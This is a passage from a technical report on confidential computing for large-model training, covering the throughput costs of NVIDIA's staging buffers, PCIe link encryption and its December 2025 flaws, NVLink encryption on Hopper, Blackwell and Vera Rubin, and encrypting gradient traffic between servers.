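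The B200 probe fills part of this gap. While the researchers copied 8.9 GB out of the GPU, OpenSSL decrypted 9.1 GB. This suggests that the driver did not send any large part of the data in plaintext. The test covered only copies out of the GPU and did not include commands or launch settings.

Gu and colleagues found no weights, gradients or training text among the readable items. The leaks reveal when the driver makes requests, frees memory or handles faults, which tells a host little more about the model than it can already learn from the size and timing of every transfer. The host can also change pointers and completion signals, which is a greater concern because it could affect what the GPU does.

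Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper does not include a reply. The tests used older drivers, so customers can ask NVIDIA whether current versions protect queue headers and completion signals.

### What the staging buffer costs

Yin and Wang measured transfers to the GPU with confidential mode off and on. The table also includes Confidential.ai's B200 result and the calculated time to load 82 GB at each speed. The 41-billion-weight model takes up 82 GB at two bytes per weight. A context is a program's session on the GPU.

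| GPU and mode | Speed to the GPU | Time to load 82 GB |
|---|---|---|
| B300, confidential mode off | 55.48 GB/s | 1.5 s |
| B300, confidential mode on, one context | 11.26 GB/s | 7.3 s |
| B300, confidential mode on, best result with several processes | 34.18 GB/s | 2.4 s |
| H200, confidential mode off | 55.32 GB/s | 1.5 s |
| H200, confidential mode on, one context | 10.03 GB/s | 8.2 s |
| B200, confidential mode on, one context | About 10 GB/s | 8.2 s |

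Transfers from the GPU slow down just as much, from 57.38 to 12.08 GB/s on the B300. The confidential speeds are similar on Hopper and Blackwell, so a newer GPU alone doesn't make this link faster. If the run divides the weights equally among eight B300s and they all load at full confidential speed at once, each needs only 0.9 seconds to load its 10.25 GB.

The two groups explain the limit differently. The Confidential.ai researchers attribute it to the CPU, because the software encrypts each GPU's traffic on a single core. One core can encrypt at most about 13.9 GB per second with AES-GCM, and encryption used about 77 percent of the core's time during large transfers. Within the same context, four threads reached the same 10.2 GB per second as one, and sixteen reached only 5.4 GB per second.

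Yin and Wang also found that running copies in parallel within one context did not increase transfer speed, but adding contexts did. On an RTX PRO 6000, the total speed rose from about 5 GB per second with one context to about 35 GB per second with 24. They also tested whether encryption was the limit by switching off parts of the CPU's hardware support for it. Disabling the basic encryption instructions cut the combined speed in both directions from 40.4 to 5.5 GB per second, but disabling only the faster, wider versions reduced it by 3.4 percent. They concluded that the main limit was the small number of secure copy channels available to each context. Whichever explanation is right, a developer can try loading weights from several processes at once.

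The size of each copy matters even more than the number of contexts. On the B200, small copies were far slower than large ones:

| Size of each copy | Speed | Time to load 82 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | 10.5 minutes |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | 44 s |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s | 17 s |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | 11 s |
| 16 MB | 9.41 GB/s | 8.7 s |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | 8.5 s |

Each copy has a fixed overhead. At 0.13 GB per second, a 4 KB copy takes about 32 microseconds, nearly all of it overhead. Yin and Wang measured 40 microseconds for a 32-byte copy from the B300 in confidential mode, compared with 17 microseconds without it. They also report about 330 microseconds per copy to the GPU, but that figure comes from their study of software that serves a language model, so it may include work besides the transfer.

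Loading time depends heavily on the loading software. They loaded GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in 287 seconds with the standard loader and in 8.4 seconds with one that spread the work over a pool of contexts. Creating the contexts for eight workers took 5.2 seconds and removing them took 3.9, so a program that loads weights repeatedly should keep the contexts open.

Confidential mode can also make a program wait for data to be copied. Training software often requests the next batch in the background while the GPU works on the current one. Yin and Wang found that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, still accepted these requests in confidential mode, but the requesting thread had to wait until the copy finished. For a 2 MB batch, the wait would be about 0.3 ms at the speed measured for 1 MB copies. A separate thread can make the request so that the main thread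 can continue.

Submitting commands to the GPU also takes longer in confidential mode. Confidential.ai found that submitting one program to a single B200 took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. With eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, a submission took about 31 microseconds. Waiting for the GPU to finish took almost no extra time.

To see how these delays add up, the researchers simulated one step of text generation, with about 181 submissions. Confidential mode raised the time for the step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. The extra 12 microseconds per submission account for about 2,200 of the 3,714 microseconds added, so other delays must also have contributed. The researchers then put the whole step in one CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU programs that the CPU submits all at once, and the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds.

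It is uncertain which part of the GPU causes the delay. The Confidential.ai researchers attribute it to the encrypted channel to the GPU System Processor. But Gu and colleagues found that this processor communicates only with the operating system's driver, and they expect program launches to use the Secure Processor or channels it sets up. In either case, making fewer submissions reduces the number of delays.

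### Letting the GPU into enclave memory

A GPU needs two PCIe standards to access the enclave's private memory directly, without a staging buffer. TDISP (the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) defines how a virtual machine checks a device and admits it to the virtual machine's trust boundary. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the traffic in the PCIe hardware and checks it for changes.

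Intel's version is called TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. In both, a trusted part of the CPU, known as the security manager, sets up the connection. On Intel systems this is the TDX module, and on AMD systems it is the platform secure processor, a small processor inside the CPU. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The host assigns the GPU to the virtual machine and starts the exchange.
2. The security manager opens an SPDM session with a trusted component in the GPU, and the two set up the keys for IDE.
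3. The virtual machine asks to lock the GPU's configuration, so that the host can't change it after the check.
4. The security manager verifies the GPU's identity and firmware measurements and passes the evidence to the virtual machine.
5. If the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the CPU lets it access that machine's private memory.

The CPU checks every later memory request from the GPU. Trusted requests carry a marker bit in the encrypted packet. The unit that handles devices' memory access lets each device reach only the memory of the virtual machine that accepted it. The host still manages the hardware, but it never receives the link's keys.

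Nertney and Mandakolathur note that both the CPU and the GPU must support TDISP and IDE, and that any PCIe switch between them must be able to pass IDE traffic through. The host's operating system and hypervisor need software to start setting up this protection, and the virtual machine's operating system needs software to lock and accept the GPU.

Direct access could close several of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found, because queues and completion signals could move from shared to private memory. It would also free the CPU core that now encrypts each GPU's traffic. If the link then ran at its normal speed, 82 GB would load in about 1.5 seconds.

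Direct access requires the virtual machine to trust the GPU more. A compromised GPU might be able to read any private memory that the virtual machine's settings allow, whereas with a staging buffer it receives only what the driver sends. This makes the GPU's attestation even more important.

### What works in late 2026

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still rely on staging buffers in the documented configurations. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes describe the single-GPU confidential modes as working "with a Bounce Buffer". Gu and colleagues note that driver 590 supports only this method on both generations. The mid-2026 B200 and B300 measurements above used 595-series drivers, and their transfers also went through staging buffers.

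NVIDIA's *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* release notes support the same conclusion. They describe a workaround "specifically for bounce-buffer CC modes" (CC stands for confidential computing) that corrects a CUDA function for timing GPU work. The Confidential.ai researchers had found that this function could return negative times and thought NVIDIA had restricted it deliberately to prevent timing leaks, but in the notes NVIDIA treats the wrong times as a fault. Developers who measure transfers should therefore check their driver version before trusting CUDA's timers.

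Linux support is arriving in stages. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, a set of proposed changes for AMD systems, describes four:

| Stage | What it adds | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | IDE encryption of the link, set up by the host | First support in Linux 6.19, February 2026 |
| 2 | Locking and accepting a device | AMD changes proposed in February 2026 |
| 3 | Secure access to private memory and device registers | Planned at that time |
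| 4 | Device certificates and measurements | Planned at that time |

Linux 6.19 came out on 8 February 2026, and KernelNewbies' *Linux 6.19* (2026) lists PCIe link encryption among its main features. In a message on LWN, a Linux news site, developers said their goal for this version was to encrypt the link without yet assigning devices to confidential virtual machines. A server running Linux 6.19 can therefore have an encrypted PCIe link and still need staging buffers.

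Intel's part of the work came later, in March, when *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026) proposed 31 changes to support link encryption with TDX Connect. Xu described the changes as a prerequisite for admitting devices to TDX virtual machines and aimed for Linux 7.1, but called that target "quite aggressive". In July, a reviewer was still commenting on one of the changes, *coco/tdx-host*.

Intel's processors were ready for TDX Connect before the software was. When Intel announced hardware support on its Xeon 6 processors with Performance-cores, it said that customers would also need PCIe devices enabled for TDX Connect and a suitable host operating system or hypervisor. The interface is still changing, and in September 2026 Intel published a draft specification for a simplified version and asked for comments.

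NVIDIA's own driver would also have to change. Linux has staging buffers for disks and network cards, and Kardashevskiy's changes stop Linux from forcing accepted devices to use them. But the Confidential.ai researchers found that GPU transfers never pass through those buffers, because NVIDIA's driver manages its own, which updating Linux would not remove.

A developer planning a run in late 2026 should therefore expect the speeds in the tables above. If a provider offers direct access, the developer should ask for the exact CPU, GPU, PCIe switch, driver and Linux versions that support it, and confirm that the virtual machine itself verifies and accepts the GPU.

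### Flaws in the IDE standard

In December 2025, three flaws in IDE became public. They are in the standard itself, so any product that followed it could have them. Four Intel employees found the flaws, and CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes them:

| Identifier | Flaw | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
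| CVE-2025-9612 | A missing check lets an attacker reorder encrypted packets | The receiver uses old data |
| CVE-2025-9613 | After a request times out, the receiver may accept a different reply with the same label | The receiver uses the wrong data, or data reaches the wrong virtual machine |
| CVE-2025-9614 | The link may not clear old packets or change its keys properly when a device moves to a new user | Writes from the previous session take effect in the new one |

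In a training run, the first flaw could make a GPU process an old batch again even though every packet was genuine. The third flaw matters most to cloud customers, who use the same GPU one after another.

Intel (2025) lists Xeon 6 processors with TDX Connect as affected, and AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) says that the EPYC 9005 series may have the flaws. The CERT Coordination Center lists NVIDIA as not affected but has no statement from the company explaining why.

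Both processor makers rate the flaws as low severity, at 1.8 out of 10, partly because the attack is complex and requires high privileges on the machine. In confidential computing, however, the untrusted host already has high privileges, so the score may understate the risk for a customer who depends on IDE. The flaws don't affect the encryption that NVIDIA's driver applies to data in staging buffers, because that encryption doesn't rely on IDE.

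PCI-SIG, the group that maintains the PCIe standards, has drafted a correction for versions 6.5 and 7.1, which manufacturers can also apply to PCIe 5 systems. Intel has published guidance on each flaw. For the third flaw, it also recommends updating to the first production release of TDX Connect, which it expected to arrive with version 2.1 of the TDX module. Operating systems and applications may not detect an attack on the link. A customer who uses direct access should therefore ask the provider which firmware version contains the corrections and check for it during attestation.

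## Protecting transfers between GPUs in one server or rack

Encrypting PCIe protects data on its way into a GPU, but the GPUs then pass weights, gradients and activations to one another over NVLink. For the 41-billion-weight model with full sharding, each GPU sends about 215 GB this way in every step. The keys the enclave shares with a GPU protect only the traffic between the two, so NVLink traffic needs separate protection.

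Normally, a program on one GPU can read another GPU's memory by address, almost as if it were local. Confidential mode stops this, even between two GPUs in the same virtual machine. In a joint NVIDIA and Microsoft talk, *Hopper Confidential Computing*, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) describe two firewalls on the H100. One keeps the CPU out of protected GPU memory, and the other blocks requests that arrive over NVLink.

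The GPU needs the NVLink firewall because it can't verify which device sent a request. On an H100 server, each GPU has 18 NVLinks connecting it to four NVSwitch chips. These wires and switches are outside the GPU packages. Without the firewall, someone who controlled a switch could pose as a neighbouring GPU and request the weights.

### The first design, with a key for each pair of GPUs

NVIDIA's original plan for Hopper used the same method as on PCIe, with a staging buffer and the GPU's copy engines. A transfer between two GPUs would work as follows:

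1. The confidential virtual machine gives both GPUs' copy engines a shared key. This happens once, before any transfers.
2. The sending GPU's copy engine reads the data from protected memory and encrypts it.
3. The ciphertext crosses NVLink to a staging buffer in the receiving GPU, in a small region of memory outside the firewall.
4. The receiving GPU's copy engine decrypts the data into protected memory.

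Other devices can access the staging buffer, but it contains only ciphertext. The design does not allow direct PCIe transfers between GPUs, so a virtual machine with several GPUs needs NVLink between all of them.

Gu and colleagues' study of the H100, also published as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), notes that each pair of GPUs needs its own keys, so eight GPUs need keys for 28 pairs. It reports that the first software releases did not support several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, so early customers could not use this design for large models.

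The extra copying would have slowed training. In a ring all-reduce, one copy engine would have to encrypt each chunk and another would have to decrypt it before the arithmetic units could add it. With eight GPUs, this delay would occur in each of the all-reduce's 14 steps. According to NVIDIA's introduction to its multi-GPU verification tool, routing data through the copy engines adds latency and limits how programs can move it.

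### Protected PCIe mode

NVIDIA dealt with the delay by removing the encryption between GPUs. In Protected PCIe mode, one confidential virtual machine receives the whole Hopper server, and the GPUs encrypt only their PCIe traffic. NVIDIA said in its release announcement that it did this to improve performance.

Protected PCIe has a weaker security model than an ordinary confidential set-up. According to NVIDIA's introduction to the tool, the ordinary set-up places the links and switches outside the trust boundary, and they must never carry readable data. Protected PCIe "adjusts the security model to trust NVLink data", so the customer has to trust the four switch chips and everyone who can open the server.

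Giving the whole server to one customer makes this assumption more reasonable, because nobody else has a GPU on the same switches. NVIDIA supports only two arrangements on a Hopper server. Either every GPU is in ordinary confidential mode and can be assigned to a separate virtual machine, or every GPU is in Protected PCIe mode and all eight are assigned to one virtual machine.

| Attacker | Effect of Protected PCIe mode |
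|---|---|
| Malicious host software | Sees only ciphertext in the staging buffers and can't read protected GPU memory |
| Another tenant | Has no access to the server's GPUs or switches |
| Someone with a PCIe analyser | Records ciphertext |
| Someone who taps NVLink | Reads weights, gradients and activations |
| Someone who inserts a device into an NVLink | Can also change them |
| Someone who tampers with a switch chip | Can read and change what passes through it, unless attestation exposes the tampering |
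| Someone inside the enclave | Controls the run |

In the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether a physical attack could compromise data on NVLink. The reply confirmed that it could, but listed practical obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may find it hard to get an analyser that can decode it. Attaching the analyser would probably mean modifying the circuit board, which might disturb the signal enough to slow the link or corrupt data, and the customer could notice this. The reply described Protected PCIe mode as an explicit trade-off between performance and security, made to meet customer demand.

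These obstacles would probably stop a curious technician. They offer much less assurance against a state-backed group that can build its own equipment, and the last one works only against a clumsy attacker.

The number of links also makes theft harder. If a GPU spreads its traffic evenly over 18 links, a tap on one would capture about 12 GB of the 215 GB it sends in each step. Each time the GPUs collected the weights, this tap would expose about 5 percent of the model. A compromised switch chip would expose more, because about a quarter of the traffic from all eight GPUs passes through it.

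An attacker might need to tamper with only one link to sabotage training. In the three-GPU example at the start, a single altered number ended up in every GPU's total. NVLink checks for transmission errors, but these checks are meant to catch accidental faults and use no secret key, so an attacker could recompute them after changing the data.

Developers also have to work around several functions missing from Protected PCIe mode. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, separate programs can't share GPU memory through CUDA's usual method, and GPUs can't exchange data directly over PCIe. NVIDIA's sample program for measuring bandwidth between GPUs fails in this mode, so operators need to test the links with NCCL, the only communication library it supports. NCCL version 2.26.2 can slow applications by up to 10 percent in this mode, a problem fixed in version 2.26.3.

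### NVLink encryption on Blackwell

Blackwell encrypts data in the NVLink hardware instead of in the copy engines. According to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the links have their own circuits that encrypt and decrypt at or near full speed. One CPU core can encrypt 13.9 GB per second, so handling NVLink's 1,800 GB per second on CPUs would take about 130 cores for each GPU.

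*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports tests in which Confidential.ai researchers moved data between four B200s in confidential mode. Some tests used the copy engines and others used the arithmetic units. Both methods worked but lost some speed. The original Hopper design would have blocked the arithmetic units from reaching another GPU's memory.

This makes it easier to run existing software. The researchers used a custom all-reduce that relies on sharing GPU memory between programs, which Protected PCIe does not support. On the B200s, the all-reduce worked in confidential mode with the same algorithm it uses outside that mode.

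NVIDIA has published little about how the link encryption works. In their high-level white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPUs use 256-bit AES-GCM on all paths in and out. A user in the forum thread reported finding no public documentation on NVLink encryption. Customers who need to know how the GPUs create and replace the link keys will have to ask NVIDIA.

Driver support arrived later than the hardware. In August 2025, the 580 driver still limited a confidential virtual machine to one Blackwell GPU. A forum user who tried to create one with eight GPUs found that NVLink did not appear, and was told that support would come in a later release. A later post confirmed that eight B200s were working with the 590 driver and full NVLink encryption. NVIDIA now says that its HGX B200 and B300 servers support encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs.

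The Confidential.ai researchers have since run confidential training on all eight GPUs of a B200 server, using driver 595.71.05. They trained a model with 41 billion weights using tensor parallelism and a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion using expert parallelism. Both methods send heavy traffic between GPUs, so these runs are good evidence that the mode works for training. The researchers measured performance but did not test whether the encryption could withstand an attack.

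Confidential mode still blocks multicast, in which an NVSwitch chip copies a single message to several GPUs. Separate keys for each pair of GPUs would explain the restriction, because GPU 3 couldn't decrypt a copy of a message that GPU 1 encrypted for GPU 2.

In fully sharded training of the 41-billion-weight model, each of eight GPUs holds 10.25 GB of the weights. Each time the GPUs collect the weights, a GPU using multicast could send its slice once, and the switches would copy it to the other seven. Without multicast, it has to send seven copies, or about 72 GB. Multicast is likely to speed this up by much less than sevenfold, because each GPU still has to receive seven slices.

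Some programs need changes as a result. For example, the researchers had to adapt a routine that combines an all-reduce with the model's next calculation so that it no longer relied on multicast.

### Separate tenants on one B300 server

Protected PCIe forces a customer who needs two GPUs to take all eight. Blackwell's encrypted mode lets a provider divide a server into partitions and rent them to different customers. Yin and Wang found 15 possible partitions on their B300 server:

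| GPUs in the partition | Number of such partitions |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 |

The provider can use any combination of partitions that don't overlap, such as one with four GPUs and two with two GPUs each. Each partition takes 10 to 20 seconds to activate or deactivate. A job that needs six GPUs has to take eight, but some jobs can use less of the server than before. For example, the 41-billion-weight model needs 656 GB, not counting activations, and four B300s have about 1,150 GB in total.

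Yin and Wang's most complete test used two GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. Each GPU could access the other's memory, and the driver reported that NVLink encryption was on. Copies between the GPUs ran at 510 GB per second, about 45 times as fast as copies from the enclave to a single B300 in confidential mode. At that speed, sending 72 GB of weights would take about 0.14 seconds.

A B300's NVLink can in theory carry 900 GB per second in each direction. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB per second with encryption on but did not repeat the test with it off, so their result doesn't establish how much encryption slowed the transfers.

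They had access to the server for a limited time, and software faults prevented some of the tests on larger partitions:

| Set-up | What worked | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|
| One tenant with two GPUs | GPU programs and copies over NVLink | All-reduce and other NCCL operations |
| Two tenants with two GPUs each | Each saw only its own GPUs, and all links were healthy | Whether one tenant could attack the other |
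| One tenant with four GPUs | All four GPUs had healthy links to one another | GPU programs, because of a fault in the container software |
| Two tenants with four GPUs each | Both started and passed GPU attestation | GPU programs |
| One tenant with eight GPUs | The layout of the links was visible | GPU programs, copies and NCCL, because of a bug in the host's Fabric Manager |

The B200 training runs provide some of the missing evidence for eight GPUs. There is less evidence on separate tenants. Yin and Wang checked what each tenant could see in normal use, but neither tenant tried to break out of its partition. The untrusted host also controls the routing between partitions, so a customer still depends on the encryption if the host misroutes traffic.

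Faults in the partitions can look like problems in the training program. On the test server, the host sometimes kept outdated information about a partition, which caused memory errors inside the virtual machine. Yin and Wang recommend checking the state of the NVLink network before starting a job.

A complete loss of NVLink is easier to spot. With NVLink disabled, NCCL switched to an ordinary network protocol that works in confidential mode and transferred data at about 10 MB per second. At that rate, the 144 GB of gradients that each GPU sends in plain data parallelism would take four hours per step.

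### Managing keys, counters and tags

Encrypting the links also creates bookkeeping for the GPUs. If each pair shares a key and keeps a separate message counter for each direction, the totals grow roughly with the square of the number of GPUs:

| GPUs | Keys | Counters | Other GPUs each one must track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 7 |
| 72 | 2,556 | 5,112 | 71 |

A single key for the whole group would be simpler and would make multicast possible, but two GPUs might then encrypt different messages with the same key and nonce, which is unsafe in AES-GCM. Giving each GPU its own range of nonces would prevent this. A group key also makes one compromised GPU more dangerous, because that GPU could read every message in the group and forge messages from any member.

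**Counters.** On PCIe, the receiver takes the next number from its own counter, which works if messages arrive in order. That order isn't guaranteed when a GPU spreads its traffic over 18 links, because a message on one link may overtake a message on another. The receiver would then use the wrong number and reject genuine data. A designer could keep a separate counter for each link or send the number with every message. Sending the number takes up bandwidth and requires the receiver to check for repeats.

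A GPU can shorten the delay by doing most of the encryption work before the data is ready. AES-GCM combines each message with a stream of bits that depends only on the key and the message number, so the GPU can generate the stream in advance. Lee and colleagues also point out that the cipher processes each block independently, so multiple circuits can generate the stream at once.

The prepared streams take up storage on the chip. Dividing that storage equally among 71 other GPUs would waste most of it during a ring all-reduce, in which each GPU sends to one neighbour and receives from another. Assigning storage according to recent traffic would be more efficient, and it suits training well because the same traffic pattern repeats in every step.

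**Tags.** Each AES-GCM tag normally takes 16 bytes. The extra traffic depends on how much data shares a tag, as the table shows for the 215 GB that each GPU sends per step in fully sharded training:

| Data covered by each tag | Extra traffic | Extra data per step |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bytes | 12.5% | 26.9 GB |
| 1 KB | 1.6% | 3.4 GB |
| 4 KB | 0.4% | 0.8 GB |

Larger groups save bandwidth but delay the check, because the receiver can't verify any of the data until the whole group has arrived. It could start using the data before then, but would need a way to undo the work if the tag was wrong. For gradients, waiting is safer, since an altered number could otherwise enter a sum and pass to the next GPU.

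The B200 measurements are consistent with NVIDIA sending one tag for every 128 bytes. That would reduce the useful bandwidth by 11.1 percent, and the Confidential.ai researchers measured losses of 10.9 to 12.0 percent with the copy engines. The match may be a coincidence, because other parts of the encryption could also slow the link.

### Racks with 72 GPUs

A GB200 NVL72 rack, with 72 GPUs and 18 switch chips, has 1,296 links to protect, compared with 144 in a B300 server. The rack's GPUs and switches are also in separate trays, so the links have to pass through connectors. This weakens the argument that an attacker would need to modify a circuit board, and leaving NVLink unencrypted would be harder to justify for a rack than for a server.

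NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026 with encryption throughout the rack. VentureBeat called it the first rack-scale system to protect the CPUs, the GPUs and the NVLink network together. The rack is now on sale.

These descriptions are evidence of what NVIDIA designed and sells, but not of how well the encryption works in use. The B200 and B300 tests used at most eight GPUs, so they can't establish how well it works in a rack with 72. Rubin's links are also twice as fast as Blackwell's, so the encryption circuits have to process twice as much data per second. VentureBeat's optimism depended on whether the attestation claims "hold up in production".

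A customer can ask the provider to demonstrate three things on a Vera Rubin rack before moving valuable weights there:

- valid attestation reports from every machine and GPU in the job;
- an all-reduce across all 72 GPUs with encryption on;
- the driver and firmware versions used for that test.

It is less clear whether the Grace Blackwell racks, the GB200 and GB300 NVL72, protect these transfers. Their GPUs belong to the same generation as the B200 and B300, so they may well have the same encryption circuits. But NVIDIA's 2026 article on confidential computing names only the RTX PRO 6000, HGX B200 and HGX B300 among its Blackwell products. VentureBeat's description of Vera Rubin as the first such rack also suggests that the Grace Blackwell racks did not offer complete protection in January.

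A customer offered confidential mode on one of these racks should ask whether it encrypts NVLink traffic between machines in the rack. If the GPUs could encrypt only traffic within one virtual machine, a job using the whole rack would still send readable weights and gradients between trays.

Partitions offer some separation between customers in a rack by controlling which GPUs can communicate, but they don't hide data from someone who taps a link, so encryption is still needed. NVIDIA's notes for its 580 driver describe a default mode for racks with several tenants, in which a GPU needs a reset when it moves to another partition. The reset should clear the previous customer's data and keys. The notes also introduce a "Trusted" partition mode with different rules for moving GPUs. The default mode is the better choice for customers who share a rack with strangers, and they can ask the provider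 to use it.

The 580 driver also lets a rack keep running at lower bandwidth if one switch tray fails or someone removes it. This may prevent a hardware fault from stopping a long training run, but it could also give someone time to tamper with the tray while the job continues. The operator should attest a returning tray before it carries traffic again, and find out why it was missing.

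## Extending protection across many servers

NVIDIA supports confidential computing across up to eight GPUs on its HGX B200 and B300 servers. A ninth GPU has to be in a second server, which has its own confidential virtual machine, keys and attestation reports. NVLink doesn't reach that server, so gradients have to travel through network cards. A Vera Rubin rack raises the limit to 72 GPUs, but a larger run still needs a network between racks. The encryption that VentureBeat describes doesn't cover that network, only the links inside the rack.

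### A gradient's path to another server

Without confidential mode, large clusters use GPUDirect RDMA, which CoreWeave's *Use GPUDirect RDMA* describes as direct memory access between GPUs in different servers. The sending server's network card reads a gradient from GPU memory over PCIe and sends it across the network. The receiving card writes it into the other GPU's memory. The gradient never enters either server's main memory, and no CPU core handles it. For the best speed, VMware recommends giving each GPU its own network card on the same PCIe switch.

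Confidential mode rules this out, because the host controls the network card and could use it to read protected GPU memory. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, data has to go from GPU to CPU, across to the other server's CPU, and then to the other GPU. With the staging buffers described earlier, the journey looks like this:

1. The first GPU encrypts the gradient and writes it to a staging buffer in its server's main memory.
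2. The driver in the first virtual machine decrypts it into private memory.
3. Network software in that machine encrypts it again, with a key it shares with the second virtual machine, and puts it in a buffer that the network card can read.
4. The card sends the ciphertext, and the second server's card writes it to a shared buffer there.
5. The second virtual machine decrypts it into private memory.
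6. Its driver encrypts it for the second GPU and writes it to another staging buffer.
7. The second GPU fetches the gradient and decrypts it into protected memory.

The gradient goes through three encryptions and three decryptions, and stops in main memory six times. RDMA avoids all of these steps. The virtual machines can't save work by forwarding the first ciphertext without decrypting it, because the second GPU doesn't have the first GPU's key.

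The developer has to set up the encryption in step 3, because confidential mode protects traffic between a virtual machine and its own GPUs but not between virtual machines. Without it, gradients would leave the server unencrypted even if every attestation report was valid.

### Why the host link becomes the narrowest point

In *Multi-Node Fine-Tuning*, Zhang used H100 servers connected by InfiniBand at 400 gigabits per second (50 GB per second). StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists network cards with twice that speed for the GB300 NVL72 rack. The confidential link between a virtual machine and one GPU carries about 10 GB per second, five to ten times slower than the network it feeds.

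Software written for RDMA may do even worse because it normally uses pinned memory, which the operating system locks in place so that devices can reach it quickly. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured only 4 to 11 GB per second from pinned memory to a B300 in confidential mode, compared with 15 GB per second from ordinary memory, which is usually slower.

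How much this matters depends on how engineers divide the model. The table compares four ways to train the 41-billion-weight model on two servers with eight GPUs each, using a batch of 4 million tokens. It assumes the GPUs in each server first combine their data over NVLink, so each GPU sends only its own share across the network.

| Division between the servers | Sent by each GPU per step | Time with RDMA at 50 GB/s | Time over the confidential link at 10 GB/s |
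|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, one copy of the model per server | 10.25 GB | 0.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Full sharding across all 16 GPUs | 15.4 GB | 0.3 s | 1.5 s |
| Pipeline, half the layers in each server | 8.2 GB | 0.2 s | 0.8 s |
| Tensor parallelism across all 16 GPUs | 1,640 GB | 33 s | 164 s |

Tensor parallelism has to stay inside a server. With only two servers, the other three add little time. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and in the Confidential.ai tests each B200 performed 550 trillion operations per second on a model of this size in confidential mode. At that rate, 16 GPUs need almost two minutes per step, so one second of transfers adds only about 1%.

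The balance changes when many more servers share the same batch, because each GPU has less arithmetic to do but about twice as much gradient data to send:

| Servers | GPUs | Arithmetic per step | Gradient transfer with RDMA | Gradient transfer over the confidential link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 112 s | 0.2 s | 1.0 s |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1.7 s | 0.4 s | 2.0 s |

Software that overlaps transfers with computation can't fully hide two seconds of transfers behind 1.7 seconds of arithmetic. A larger batch would help, because the arithmetic grows with the number of tokens while the size of the gradients stays the same. With a batch of 60 million tokens, the arithmetic would take about 26 seconds.

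These times are optimistic because they omit the network encryption in steps 3 and 5. At 13.9 GB per second per core, sending and receiving 10 GB per second would occupy about two more CPU cores for each GPU. Each step of an exchange also has its own encryption, so delays grow with the number of steps. Lee and colleagues tested at most four GPUs, whose ring all-reduce takes six steps, but a ring of 128 servers takes 254. Large runs would therefore do better with a tree-shaped exchange, which takes fewer steps.

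Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin racks may avoid the bottleneck because their CPUs and GPUs communicate over a link faster than PCIe. StorageReview lists this link at 900 GB per second for the GB300 rack and 1,800 GB per second for Vera Rubin. If the hardware can encrypt the link at close to full speed, the network card again becomes the slowest part of the path. NVIDIA has not published a measurement of the link's speed in confidential mode.

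### Encrypting the network

Remedies differ in where encryption starts. Encryption that starts in the network card protects data on the cable and in the network switches, but the data has already passed through the host by then.

| Remedy | Where encryption starts | Protects the cable | Protects data from the host | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections between virtual machines | In the virtual machine | Yes | Yes | Works, but needs the detour through both CPUs |
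| Encryption in the network card | In the card | Yes | No | On sale |
| GPU and card both admitted through TDISP | In the GPU, then again in the card | Only if the card also encrypts network traffic | Yes | Not yet available for this purpose |
| Ultra Ethernet's security layer | In the card | Yes | Only if the virtual machine has admitted the card | Published standard |
| UALink's security layer | In the accelerator | Yes | Yes, if attested software controls the keys | Published standard |

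Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports NVIDIA's claim that its DOCA networking software can encrypt traffic in Vera Rubin systems at up to 800 gigabits per second. That is ten times the speed of the confidential host link. DOCA runs on the BlueField-4, a network card with its own 64-core processor. The card takes over networking, storage and encryption from the server's main processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. In a public cloud, the provider usually runs the software on such a card, so a customer who distrusts the provider still has to encrypt data before the card receives it. The card's own encryption then adds little protection.

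TDISP, the standard for admitting a device to a virtual machine's trust boundary, could change this. If the virtual machine verified both the GPU and the network card, the card could read gradients directly from the GPU over an encrypted PCIe link. The PCIe encryption stops at the card, so the card would also have to encrypt what it sends, with keys that the host never receives. The customer would also have to trust the card's firmware, which is a large assumption for a card with 64 cores.

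The Confidential.ai researchers expect direct RDMA to become possible once a platform supports TDISP for both the GPU and the network card together, but say the necessary hardware and drivers are not yet shipping for the system they tested.

Ultra Ethernet, a networking standard for AI clusters and supercomputers, includes optional encryption between network endpoints. These endpoints are normally network cards, so the encryption has the same weakness as other network card encryption unless the virtual machine can verify the card. UALink is an open alternative to NVLink that connects accelerators directly. Its encryption can begin inside the accelerator, which hides the data from the host as well. But UALink connects accelerators in one rack or a few neighbouring racks, so larger clusters would still need a network.

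### Verifying each server before it joins

A run on 128 Blackwell servers requires checking 1,152 attestation reports, one for each server's CPU and one for each of its eight GPUs. One compromised server can expose the run. With data parallelism between servers, each server holds the whole model, so an attacker who controlled one could read the model and send false gradients to the others.
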